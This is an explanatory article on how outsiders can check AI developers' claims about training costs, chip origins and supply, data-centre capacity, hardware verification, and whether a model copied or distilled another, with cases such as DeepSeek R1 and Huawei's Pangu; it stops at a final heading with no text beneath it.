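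A rough calculation casts doubt on that for R1. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each of DeepSeek's H800s produces an average of 1,850 tokens a second when generating answers. That is 6.7 million tokens an hour, so at $2 per GPU-hour, each million tokens costs about $0.30. This is close to the discounted price DeepSeek was then charging for V3, but about a seventh of the $2.20 it charged for R1, which is the same size. The estimate leaves out the cost of reading users' prompts, idle chips and the free chatbot, so DeepSeek's real margin was smaller. But the company could charge that much for R1 without necessarily losing money, and the price is almost no evidence of what training cost.

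The price gap has narrowed since, though it remains large. In 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens of output for V4 Pro and OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. Models need different numbers of tokens for the same task, so these prices alone don't show which model is cheaper to use. For that reason, CAISI compared the cost of running whole benchmarks.

### The $294,000 for R1

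SemiAnalysis noted in January 2025 that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing R1 took, and said this was "not an accident", because the number would show that DeepSeek had more chips than people thought. Epoch estimated it at about $1 million by multiplying the number of training steps by the questions, answers and tokens in each step. It took some of these inputs from an earlier DeepSeek project, and considered its estimate equally likely to be too high or too low.

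DeepSeek released the figures that September, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its cost table lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000. Epoch's estimate was more than three times too high. It had assumed, for example, that the model wrote 64 answers to each question, but the real number was 16.

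If DeepSeek's figures are right, the work needed only 512 chips for about twelve days, and SemiAnalysis's explanation for the missing number was wrong. The figures are consistent with each other, but peer reviewers don't normally inspect a company's server logs. The total also leaves out V3, which R1 was built on. It counts only H800s, so it excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which used A100s.

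News reports varied in how carefully they explained the $294,000 figure. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that it came on top of about $6 million for the base model. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* also mentioned the base model's cost, but still presented the $294,000 as refuting a forecast that new models might one day cost $100 billion. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* attributed the whole sum to 80 hours on 512 chips, which would cost only $82,000 at $2 per chip per hour. The other $212,000 was for R1-Zero and the training examples.

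### Estimates when developers publish less

Few developers disclose as much as DeepSeek did for V3. The table shows what an outsider can still work out for four models from 2025 and 2026. The central estimates assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour and, where the hours are unknown, 35% utilisation on Hopper chips, measured by the 16-bit standard. The ranges cover prices of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and utilisation of 25% to 45%.

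| Model | Published information | Estimated cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | Weights, tokens, GPU-hours | $12 million | $9 million to $18 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Weights, GPU-hours | $4.2 million | $3 million to $6 million |
| MiniMax-M1, continued pre-training only | Weights, tokens | $3.3 million | $2 million to $7 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, pre-training only | Weights, tokens | $16 million | $9 million to $33 million |

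The estimate for gpt-oss has a narrow range because OpenAI published the chip-hours, but outsiders can't check that figure without knowing the number of tokens. The model uses only about 5 billion weights at a time, so if the chips had run at 35% utilisation throughout the 2.1 million hours, they could have processed more than 80 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as V3 trained on. More likely, the chips were less busy, perhaps because OpenAI spent much of the time on reinforcement learning. In that stage the model generates its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity unused.

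MiniMax's published cost for M1, $0.53 million, covers even less than DeepSeek's figure did. It covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. It leaves out the cost of the existing model MiniMax started from and of training that model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, which probably cost about six times as much as the reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4 Pro uses 49 billion weights at a time and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. The same calculation still gives a cost, but the highest estimate is nearly four times the lowest. The range would be wider if DeepSeek used other chips, because the peak speed and hourly price would change.

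For closed models such as GPT-5.5, outsiders usually have to guess the number of weights and training tokens. If the guess for the weights could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and the guess for the tokens by a factor of two, the estimated computation could be six times too high or too low, before counting uncertainty about chips and prices. If the two errors are independent, a factor of about 3.7 is more typical. With an estimate like that, outsiders can tell a $10 million run from a $1 billion one, but not whether a developer has exaggerated by half.

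## Which chips were used, and how many

Estimating a model's cost requires knowing which chips the developer used. American export restrictions may give Chinese developers a reason to hide foreign chips and advertise domestic ones. Outsiders can investigate by taking chips apart, photographing the buildings that house them, adding up what factories and traders supply, or looking for clues in a developer's code.

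### Opening a chip

A teardown laboratory removes a chip's packaging to examine what is inside. An AI processor contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and usually stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. The layout and markings help identify the designer. To identify the factory, the laboratory cuts through the die and measures its smallest features under an electron microscope, because each manufacturing process has characteristic dimensions.

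A single measurement can mislead about how advanced a chip is. Tom's Hardware describes a SemiAnalysis teardown of a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC's process packs transistors 38% less densely than Intel's, even though the Huawei chip's finest metal lines are closer together, repeating every 32.5 nanometres compared with 36 in a current Intel processor.

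In 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei product and found a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. TechInsights alerted TSMC, which notified the US government (Freifeld, 2024, *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding*). TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

The die showed who had made it but not how Huawei had obtained it, which TSMC's order records could help establish. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024) relayed a Reuters report that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips identical to the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. According to Fortune (2024), Taiwan's economic ministry said that shipments to the client, which it did not name, had stopped by October 11.

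TechInsights later opened several samples of the 910C, which combines two 910B dies. It again found TSMC dies, along with older memory from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC said the dies appeared to match those from 2024 and were not newer. TSMC has an interest in saying this, since newer dies would suggest that its controls had failed again, but TechInsights has the images and could contradict it. Both memory makers said they followed the export rules, and Bloomberg could not establish when or how Huawei got the memory.

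The main error in a teardown is generalising from a few chips. If a laboratory opened three randomly chosen processors and found TSMC dies in all of them, up to 63% of all such processors could still have dies from elsewhere, at the usual 95% confidence level. Laboratories also have to examine whatever they can obtain, which may not be a random sample. In 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC had made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, and later that SMIC was handling all current high-volume production. Both can be true if Huawei was still using up a stockpile of TSMC dies.

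TechInsights sells its analysis of the 910C to subscribers (TechInsights, 2025), so most readers see only a summary. However, a rival laboratory with a 910C can repeat the analysis.

### From cooling towers to computing power

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre indicates how much computing it can support. Epoch AI identifies the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images, then calculates:

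> IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
>
> number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, apply this method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. Elsewhere, water vapour over a tower and coloured "ghosts" around fan blades, which indicate movement, suggested that three of four suitable buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives most of the other numbers needed to follow the calculation:

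| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power the cooling could support | Four buildings | 286 MW |
| Power in use | Three buildings, with about 76% of racks filled | 170 MW |
| Chips | 170 MW ÷ about 1,500 watts per chip | 113,000 |
| Peak operations per second | 113,000 × 1.42 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Peak operations per day | 1.6 × 10²⁰ × 86,400 seconds | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

The 1,500 watts is the average implied by Epoch's totals.

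The last row counts 8-bit operations at full speed, which no real training run achieves. With 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed, and 35% utilisation, the site could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ useful operations a day. It could then match DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training computation in about four days, if all the chips could work efficiently on one model. Satellite images can't show whether anyone has trained such a model there.

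Epoch puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cooling is one source of error, although Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch also can't see the chips at Horinger, so it infers their type from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened.

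#### Seven per cent of Colossus 2

The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Horinger has about 7% of that, or 3% to 13% if all the uncertainty is in the Huawei figure.

SpaceX's filing to go public describes about 440,000 processors at Colossus 2, some of them in an expansion that Epoch judged complete based on its cooling and power equipment. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the processors total about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei has published nothing comparable about its Horinger site. That site has 7% as much computing capacity as Colossus 2 but uses 18% as much power, so Nvidia's chips do about two and a half times as much computing per watt.

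The 7% compares two sites, not two countries, and Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% of Colossus 2. Epoch lists ByteDance only as a possible owner and user, because images rarely show who is renting the machines. Epoch's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so it could be missing large sites.

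Satellite images are better at catching large exaggerations. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 2 had only 350 megawatts of cooling, although Elon Musk had claimed a gigawatt. Epoch estimates that the site reached 946 megawatts in June, so Musk's claim was several months premature.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as an independent check on companies and, eventually, on international agreements. The study draws on Epoch's project, to which its author contributed, so it doesn't independently confirm Epoch's numbers.

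### Counting the supply

A national total has to include sites that nobody has found. Analysts estimate it from the supply side:

> chips available = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad − chips retired

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up these sources and estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. SemiAnalysis did a similar count for one company, DeepSeek.

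Domestic production is the easiest part to cross-check because analysts can count finished processors and their components separately. One estimate of the number of components comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank whose sources TrendForce quotes.

| Quantity | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend processors shipped in 2024 | 507,000, mostly 910B | SemiAnalysis |
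| Ascend processors shipped in 2025 | 805,000, including 653,000 910C | SemiAnalysis |
| Ascend processors sold by March 2026 | 907,000 910C and 600,000 910B | Cottier and Bye |
| TSMC dies that Huawei obtained | Over 2 million | CSIS's sources |
| TSMC dies that Huawei obtained | 2.9 million | SemiAnalysis, quoted by Bloomberg |

Since each 910C contains two dies, the Huawei shipments that SemiAnalysis estimates for 2024 and 2025 would have required about 2 million dies, not counting those lost in assembly. By either estimate, the stockpile could have supplied nearly all of them. Huawei's shipments in those years are therefore weak evidence of how many advanced dies China can make itself.

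The scarcest component limits a chipmaker's output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2026, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips also do less with each unit of memory. Estimates of memory smuggling could therefore be far off without changing the conclusion that Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's that year.

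Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article arguing for export controls, says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. The two claims are hard to reconcile. A hundredfold increase from a twenty-fifth would give Huawei four times Nvidia's present output, so Nvidia would have to grow more than eightfold for the Council's claim to hold. The Council may be starting from a much lower estimate of Huawei's production.

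Imports are harder to count. Customs records show what shippers declare, including the destination. A server sold legally in Singapore can continue to China under a false description, and Singapore's records will still look normal. Chips that a Chinese company rents abroad never appear in Chinese customs records. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand.

Smuggling prosecutions can document particular shipments with invoices and serial numbers, but they cover only the smugglers investigators caught. If cases covered 20,000 chips and the authorities caught between 5% and 20% of the traffic, the total would be between 100,000 and 400,000. The catch rate is a guess, and it adds far more uncertainty to the total than the court records do.

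Legal sales could exceed all of this. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a scenario in which the United States lets Nvidia export three million H200 chips to China in a year. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so those exports alone would exceed ChinaTalk's central estimate of everything available to China.

### Huang's testimony and who gains

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. This was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

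The admission went against Nvidia's interest, because evidence of smuggling makes tighter rules more likely, but it added little to what most people already believed. For a reader who was 95% sure that smuggling occurred, even a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability only to 99.7%. The admission also doesn't show how many chips were smuggled. Huang's assurance about compliance is an ordinary self-interested statement, and CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that some lawmakers accused him of lying about sales in China. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records that senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Megaspeed's delivery records would be better evidence about those sales than anything Huang could say.

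Nvidia benefits when Washington thinks Huawei is strong, because that supports the argument that export controls only hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has called the shift to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Huawei also wants to look strong, to win customers, so the two companies' interests do not conflict on this question.

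Huawei's comparisons can be accurate and still flatter it. zhangxinyue (2025) reported Huawei's 2025 claim that its Atlas 950 system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, and noted that independent verification was limited. The Atlas 950 contains 8,192 processors and the NVL144 contains 144 dies, so if the claim is right, each Huawei processor has about an eighth of the computing power of one Nvidia die.

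The Chinese government gains when its industry looks self-sufficient. A Huawei executive has said that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. American officials who run the controls want them to seem effective, but those asking for more staff or stricter laws gain from evidence of leaks. A high estimate of smuggling can be used to argue for tighter controls or to argue that controls don't work.

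### Clues in the software

A developer's code and weights can suggest which chips it used, partly through their number formats. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that the Ascend 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. A model whose training relied on them was therefore probably trained on other chips. The published weights alone can't show which format was used in training, because a developer can train with 16-bit numbers and convert the weights afterwards. The clue is also becoming less useful, since Huawei's newer Ascend 950 supports 8-bit floating point.

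Another clue is a developer's kernels, the small programs that carry out a calculation efficiently on a particular type of chip. Writing good ones takes skill. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its kernel libraries. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe this as a trade in which Huawei gets a leading developer to make its chips useful and DeepSeek gets chips it can buy. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

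The kernels show that DeepSeek has invested in running its models on Ascend chips, but not which chips trained any given model, because a developer can train on Nvidia hardware and write Ascend kernels later. Code for Nvidia chips is equally weak evidence against a claim that a model was trained on domestic chips, since a developer may support several kinds of chip.

Sometimes outsiders can at least check whether enough chips existed for a hardware claim to be true. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic processors. That is under half of Epoch's estimate for Horinger and a small fraction of the Ascend processors that Huawei has sold, so enough chips existed. This doesn't show that Meituan trained the model on them, and only Meituan has the training logs.

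### Serving a model is not training it

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and said the chips were already handling large-scale user traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the release as production code for inference, or running a finished model to answer users.

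*DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives DeepSeek's performance figures. With prompts averaging 98,440 tokens, half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each user received about 138 tokens a second. The headline presents the second figure as the output of a single chip, but according to the text it is the speed of one stream, and a chip can serve many streams at once.

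DeepSeek also reported that each chip reads 26,030 tokens of new prompt a second, or 929,600 counting text whose processed form the system had saved. It said 97.2% of the input was saved text, which leaves 2.8% new. The figures are consistent, since 26,030 ÷ 0.028 is about 929,600, but the larger one mostly reflects how repetitive the prompts were.

Anyone with the same Huawei machines can run the code and test these speeds, but outsiders can't check how much of DeepSeek's traffic the machines carry. "Large-scale" could mean 5% of that traffic or most of it.

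Even if Ascend chips carried all the traffic, that wouldn't show they had trained the model. A service can divide its users among many separate copies of a model, and if one copy fails, the others carry on. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks, exchanging results constantly, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up all of them. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a group of 128 serving users would have a failure about every two weeks, while a training run on 10,000 would have one about every four and a half hours. Training also takes about three times as many operations per token as serving, more memory and often more precise arithmetic.

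The best evidence about DeepSeek's plans is a Bloomberg report, which TechNode (2026) summarised in September, that DeepSeek intended to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and had no current plans to train on them. The report relied on unnamed sources, and plans can change. Even so, anyone who says that V4.1 Flash shows China can train frontier models without Nvidia needs evidence from the training run itself.

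### Verification built into the hardware

Chips could supply some of that evidence. The simplest proposal is a location check, in which a trusted server sends a chip an unpredictable message and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore could show that a chip had not moved to mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks also cause delays. The check fails if someone extracts the key.

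Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location. Voluntary checks help honest customers prove where their chips are, but smugglers can leave the software off. A missing location report is suspicious only if all other customers have to send one.

Signed workload records would show what a chip did. Some commercial AI chips can already sign a statement identifying themselves and the low-level software they are running, and cloud companies use this to reassure customers that nobody has tampered with a machine. A record detailed enough to show which model a chip trained, and for how long, is still a research goal. The verifier would also need a complete list of the developer's chips, because the developer could otherwise leave some out.

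Retraining could test such a record. The developer saves copies of the model throughout the run and commits to them with cryptographic hashes, along with the data used between each copy and the next. A verifier picks some of these segments at random, repeats the training and compares the results. If the developer falsified 5% of the segments, checking 50 of them would catch at least one 92% of the time:

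> chance of detection = 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

For a run of 1,000 segments, this would take about 5% of the original computation, which for DeepSeek V3's pre-training would cost about $270,000 at the company's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Researchers have tried versions of the idea on small models, but nobody routinely uses it to verify frontier training. Because of tiny rounding differences between chips, a rerun may not match exactly even if the developer was honest, so the verifier has to allow some error, which a dishonest developer could exploit. The developer also has to give the verifier its training data. A successful rerun confirms the run the developer disclosed but doesn't reveal failed runs or experiments elsewhere.

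*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling how companies run finished models. The technology underlying fifteen of them is already in commercial use, though the paper explains that this is a low bar. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. That case is the hardest problem for hardware verification between the United States and China, because each would be checking machines the other holds, and China's machines would increasingly contain Huawei-designed chips.

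## Whether a model was copied from or trained on another

A developer that trains on its own chips may still have started from another company's weights or trained its model on another company's outputs. These two accusations require different evidence. Anyone with both models' weight files can usually tell whether the models share weights, often with near certainty. Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, is harder to prove because it transfers no weights, only patterns of writing and reasoning that the model could also have learned elsewhere.

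### Testing for shared weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models began training from independent random weights. The p-value is the probability of a match at least as close as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. Two models count as independent here even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

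The method relies on the order of a network's hidden units, the simple processing units inside each layer, being arbitrary. Swapping unit 12 with unit 4,000, along with all their connections, gives a model with exactly the same outputs. The random starting weights favour no position and the usual training methods treat every position alike, so training is just as likely to produce the shuffled model as the original.

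This gives a tester as many comparison models as they want without training any:

1. Measure how closely model A's weights match model B's, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure again. Do this 99 times, for example.
3. See where the original ranks among the shuffled copies.

> p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that match B at least as well as the original) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled copies)

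The test ranks model A and copies of A with their units shuffled by how closely each matches model B. If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If B started from A's weights, unit 12 in B still resembles unit 12 in A, and the original ranks first. With 99 copies, that gives a p-value of 0.01. The p-value is exact regardless of what data the developers used or how B was trained, so an accuser doesn't have to trust B's developer.

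Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a huge number of copies. A faster version pairs each unit in A with the most similar unit in B and checks whether the pairing keeps the units in order. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. It found all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the software to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). One of the related models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but had been trained on 750 billion more tokens. In four unrelated pairs that the paper reports in detail, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

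Comparing outputs worked less well on the same models. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

The weight test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. The test can't show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third, but release dates often can.

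### Disguised copies

Someone who copies a model can defeat this test by shuffling the copy's hidden units before releasing it. The copy works as before, but its unit 12 no longer corresponds to the original's unit 12, so the p-value is no longer low. A high p-value therefore doesn't rule out copying by a developer that had a reason to hide it.

The robust version of the test relies on each hidden unit having two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and the up projection, as in many language models. A copier who shuffles the units has to shuffle both sets in the same way to keep the model working. The tester pairs the units of the two models twice, once using the gates and once using the up projections, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They agree if one model is a copy of the other, however the copier shuffled the units, but only by chance if the models are independent.

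This version doesn't guarantee an exact p-value, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. Zhu and colleagues also tried to evade detection by replacing blocks of a Llama 2 descendant, one at a time, with new blocks trained from scratch to imitate them. The test still detected the relationship in all 32 cases. It also works across different architectures, and identified which blocks Meta had probably kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

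Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, begin with the embeddings, a table in which each token has its own row of numbers. They find the rotation or reordering that best lines up the two models' tables. If the models divide text into different tokens, they compare only the tokens that both use. The chance of a good match between unrelated models is then roughly:

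> p ≈ d! × e^(−t²/2)

Here d is the number of columns in the table and t measures the alignment, up to a maximum of d. The factor d! accounts for every possible order of the columns. With 5,000 columns, an alignment of about 275, or 5.5% of the maximum, is significant, so a small trace of the original weights is enough for detection. The method classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models. However, according to the paper, some combinations of changes might still escape detection.

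### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), uses a simpler measure than the tests above. For each layer, it calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices. This gives every model four curves across its layers, and the paper compares models by how closely their curves correlate.

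The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 and averaged 0.927, while most pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means copying an ordinary model's layers into a mixture of experts and training the result further.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also called Pangu the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, a claim that would be misleading if the model had started from Qwen's weights.

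HonestAGI's measure has some support. It correctly linked several models to their known ancestors. For example, it linked a Qwen mixture-of-experts model to the smaller model Alibaba had upcycled it from. Zhang and Goldstein found the method 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench.

The evidence about Pangu is still much weaker than an exact p-value would be. Each curve has only one number per layer, and if neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, high correlations can arise by chance more often than standard formulas assume. Different Qwen models had correlations of up to 0.9 with each other, which Yoon and colleagues attributed to shared infrastructure and methods. A training recipe like Alibaba's might therefore explain much of Pangu's 0.927 correlation. HonestAGI also compared twelve models, or 66 pairs. If 1% of unrelated pairs look related, and the pairs are independent, there is about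 a 48% chance that at least one of 66 unrelated pairs will look related.

HonestAGI also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported. The notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code. Developers often reuse code openly, so this is weak evidence that Huawei copied the model's weights. Huawei replied that it had properly licensed and marked its open-source components, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

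Pangu's weights are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation or run one of the stronger tests. The accuser's anonymity and the removal of the analysis from GitHub therefore matter less than they would if the claim rested on testimony. Even a positive result would not settle how independent Pangu is. Huawei says it trained the model on 13 trillion tokens, so much of the model's ability could have come from that training even if it began as Qwen.

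### When outsiders see only the outputs

Outsiders can't run these tests on a closed model because they have no weights to compare. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the suspect model and its alleged parent random prompts with no obvious continuation and count how often the two choose the same next token. They then compare the suspect with several unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with its alleged parent significantly more often than with any control, they conclude that it derives from that parent.

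In trials covering more than 600 models, 5% to 10% of the cases this method flagged were wrong (a precision of 90% to 95%), and it missed 10% to 20% of the real cases (a recall of 80% to 90%). The models were small, with at most 4 billion weights, and the trials did not include attempts to evade the test.

The precision also depends on what share of the suspected pairs are related. Suppose half the pairs in a trial are related, and the method has a precision of 92.5% and a recall of 85%. It then wrongly flags about 7% of unrelated pairs. If people used it to check accusations, and only one in twenty was true, about 60% of the pairs it flagged would be unrelated.

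Similar outputs can also come from similar training data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 models 250 factual prompts and compared each model's 20 most likely next tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.48 between models trained on identical data without shared weights, 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their known bases, and 0.22 between models with no documented relationship. The two higher figures come from only three pairs each, but they show that models can strongly resemble each other without copied weights.

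Outputs are stronger evidence that one model derives from another when they reveal knowledge that few models could have. Zhang and Goldstein cite a dispute over whether the model Llama3-V derived from another model, MiniCPM. Testers asked for the modern equivalents of rare characters from ancient Chinese oracle bones, which an unrelated model would be unlikely to know.

### Finding the teacher

For distillation, the obvious approach is to check whether the suspected student finds a teacher's writing easy to predict. This works badly, because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, therefore compare the student with an earlier version of itself, called the reference:

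> score for a teacher = reference's loss on the teacher's text − student's loss on the same text

The loss measures how badly a model predicts each token, so a high score means the student predicts that candidate's answers better than the reference does. Suppose the loss on one candidate's answers is 1.2 for the reference and 0.9 for the student, and the loss on another candidate's answers is 0.8 for the reference and 0.75 for the student. The first candidate scores 0.30 and the second scores 0.05, so the first is the more likely teacher, even though the student predicts the second's answers better.

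In controlled experiments, Rawat and colleagues distilled small students from three known teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. The method picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Ranking the candidates by the student's loss alone, without the reference, never put the right teacher first for students of two of the three teachers. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to leave a detectable trace.

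The method also found the right teacher, out of ten candidates, for all seven real models in the main test, but all seven had the same teacher, DeepSeek's R1, whose full reasoning is public. When the researchers hid that reasoning and used only R1's final answers, the method didn't identify the teacher of any model. This limitation is serious because many closed reasoning models show users only their answers or a summary of their reasoning. If a developer accuses another of distilling such a model, as in the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, it can't expect this method to settle the matter for outsiders.

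### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

Those results assume that one of the candidates really was the teacher. To decide whether any of them was, the method takes the gap between the two highest scores and reports distillation only if the gap exceeds a threshold. The right threshold turns out to depend heavily on the teacher:

| Where the threshold came from | Where it was applied | Correct decisions |
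|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | The same experiments | 65 of 76 (85.5%) |
| Controlled experiments | Seven real models | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |
| Six of the real models | The seventh, in turn | 26 of 28 (92.9%) |
| Students of two teachers | Students of a third teacher | 46 of 76 (60.5%) |

The true teacher was among the candidates in half of these trials, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The fixed threshold was barely better than that on the real models. It did much better when the researchers reset it using other students of R1, but an investigator would need to know the likely teacher to reset it this way.

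False accusations are the greater worry. For each of the 19 controlled students, the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, so the correct answer was "none of these". When they set the threshold using students of other teachers, the method incorrectly identified a teacher for five of the 19. Four of these five errors were among the six students of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, retested the method on twelve models that other groups had trained further after distillation from R1. With mathematics prompts and the right reference, it identified R1 for all twelve, but for only three when the reference was a version that had already been through distillation. Even with the right reference, it identified R1 for none of the models on one set of conversation prompts and for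 four on another.

Jang and colleagues propose an alternative that needs only text. It replaces each word with its part of speech, counts short sequences such as adjective-noun-verb, and looks for a candidate whose counts are unusually close to the student's. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve models on every set of prompts, and in controlled experiments it identified no teacher when the true one was not among the candidates. It did much worse when the candidates included models closely related to the teacher. Jang and colleagues also found that further training could erase the traces of an earlier teacher, and they warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use".

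### Tentative results on R1, QwQ and gpt-oss

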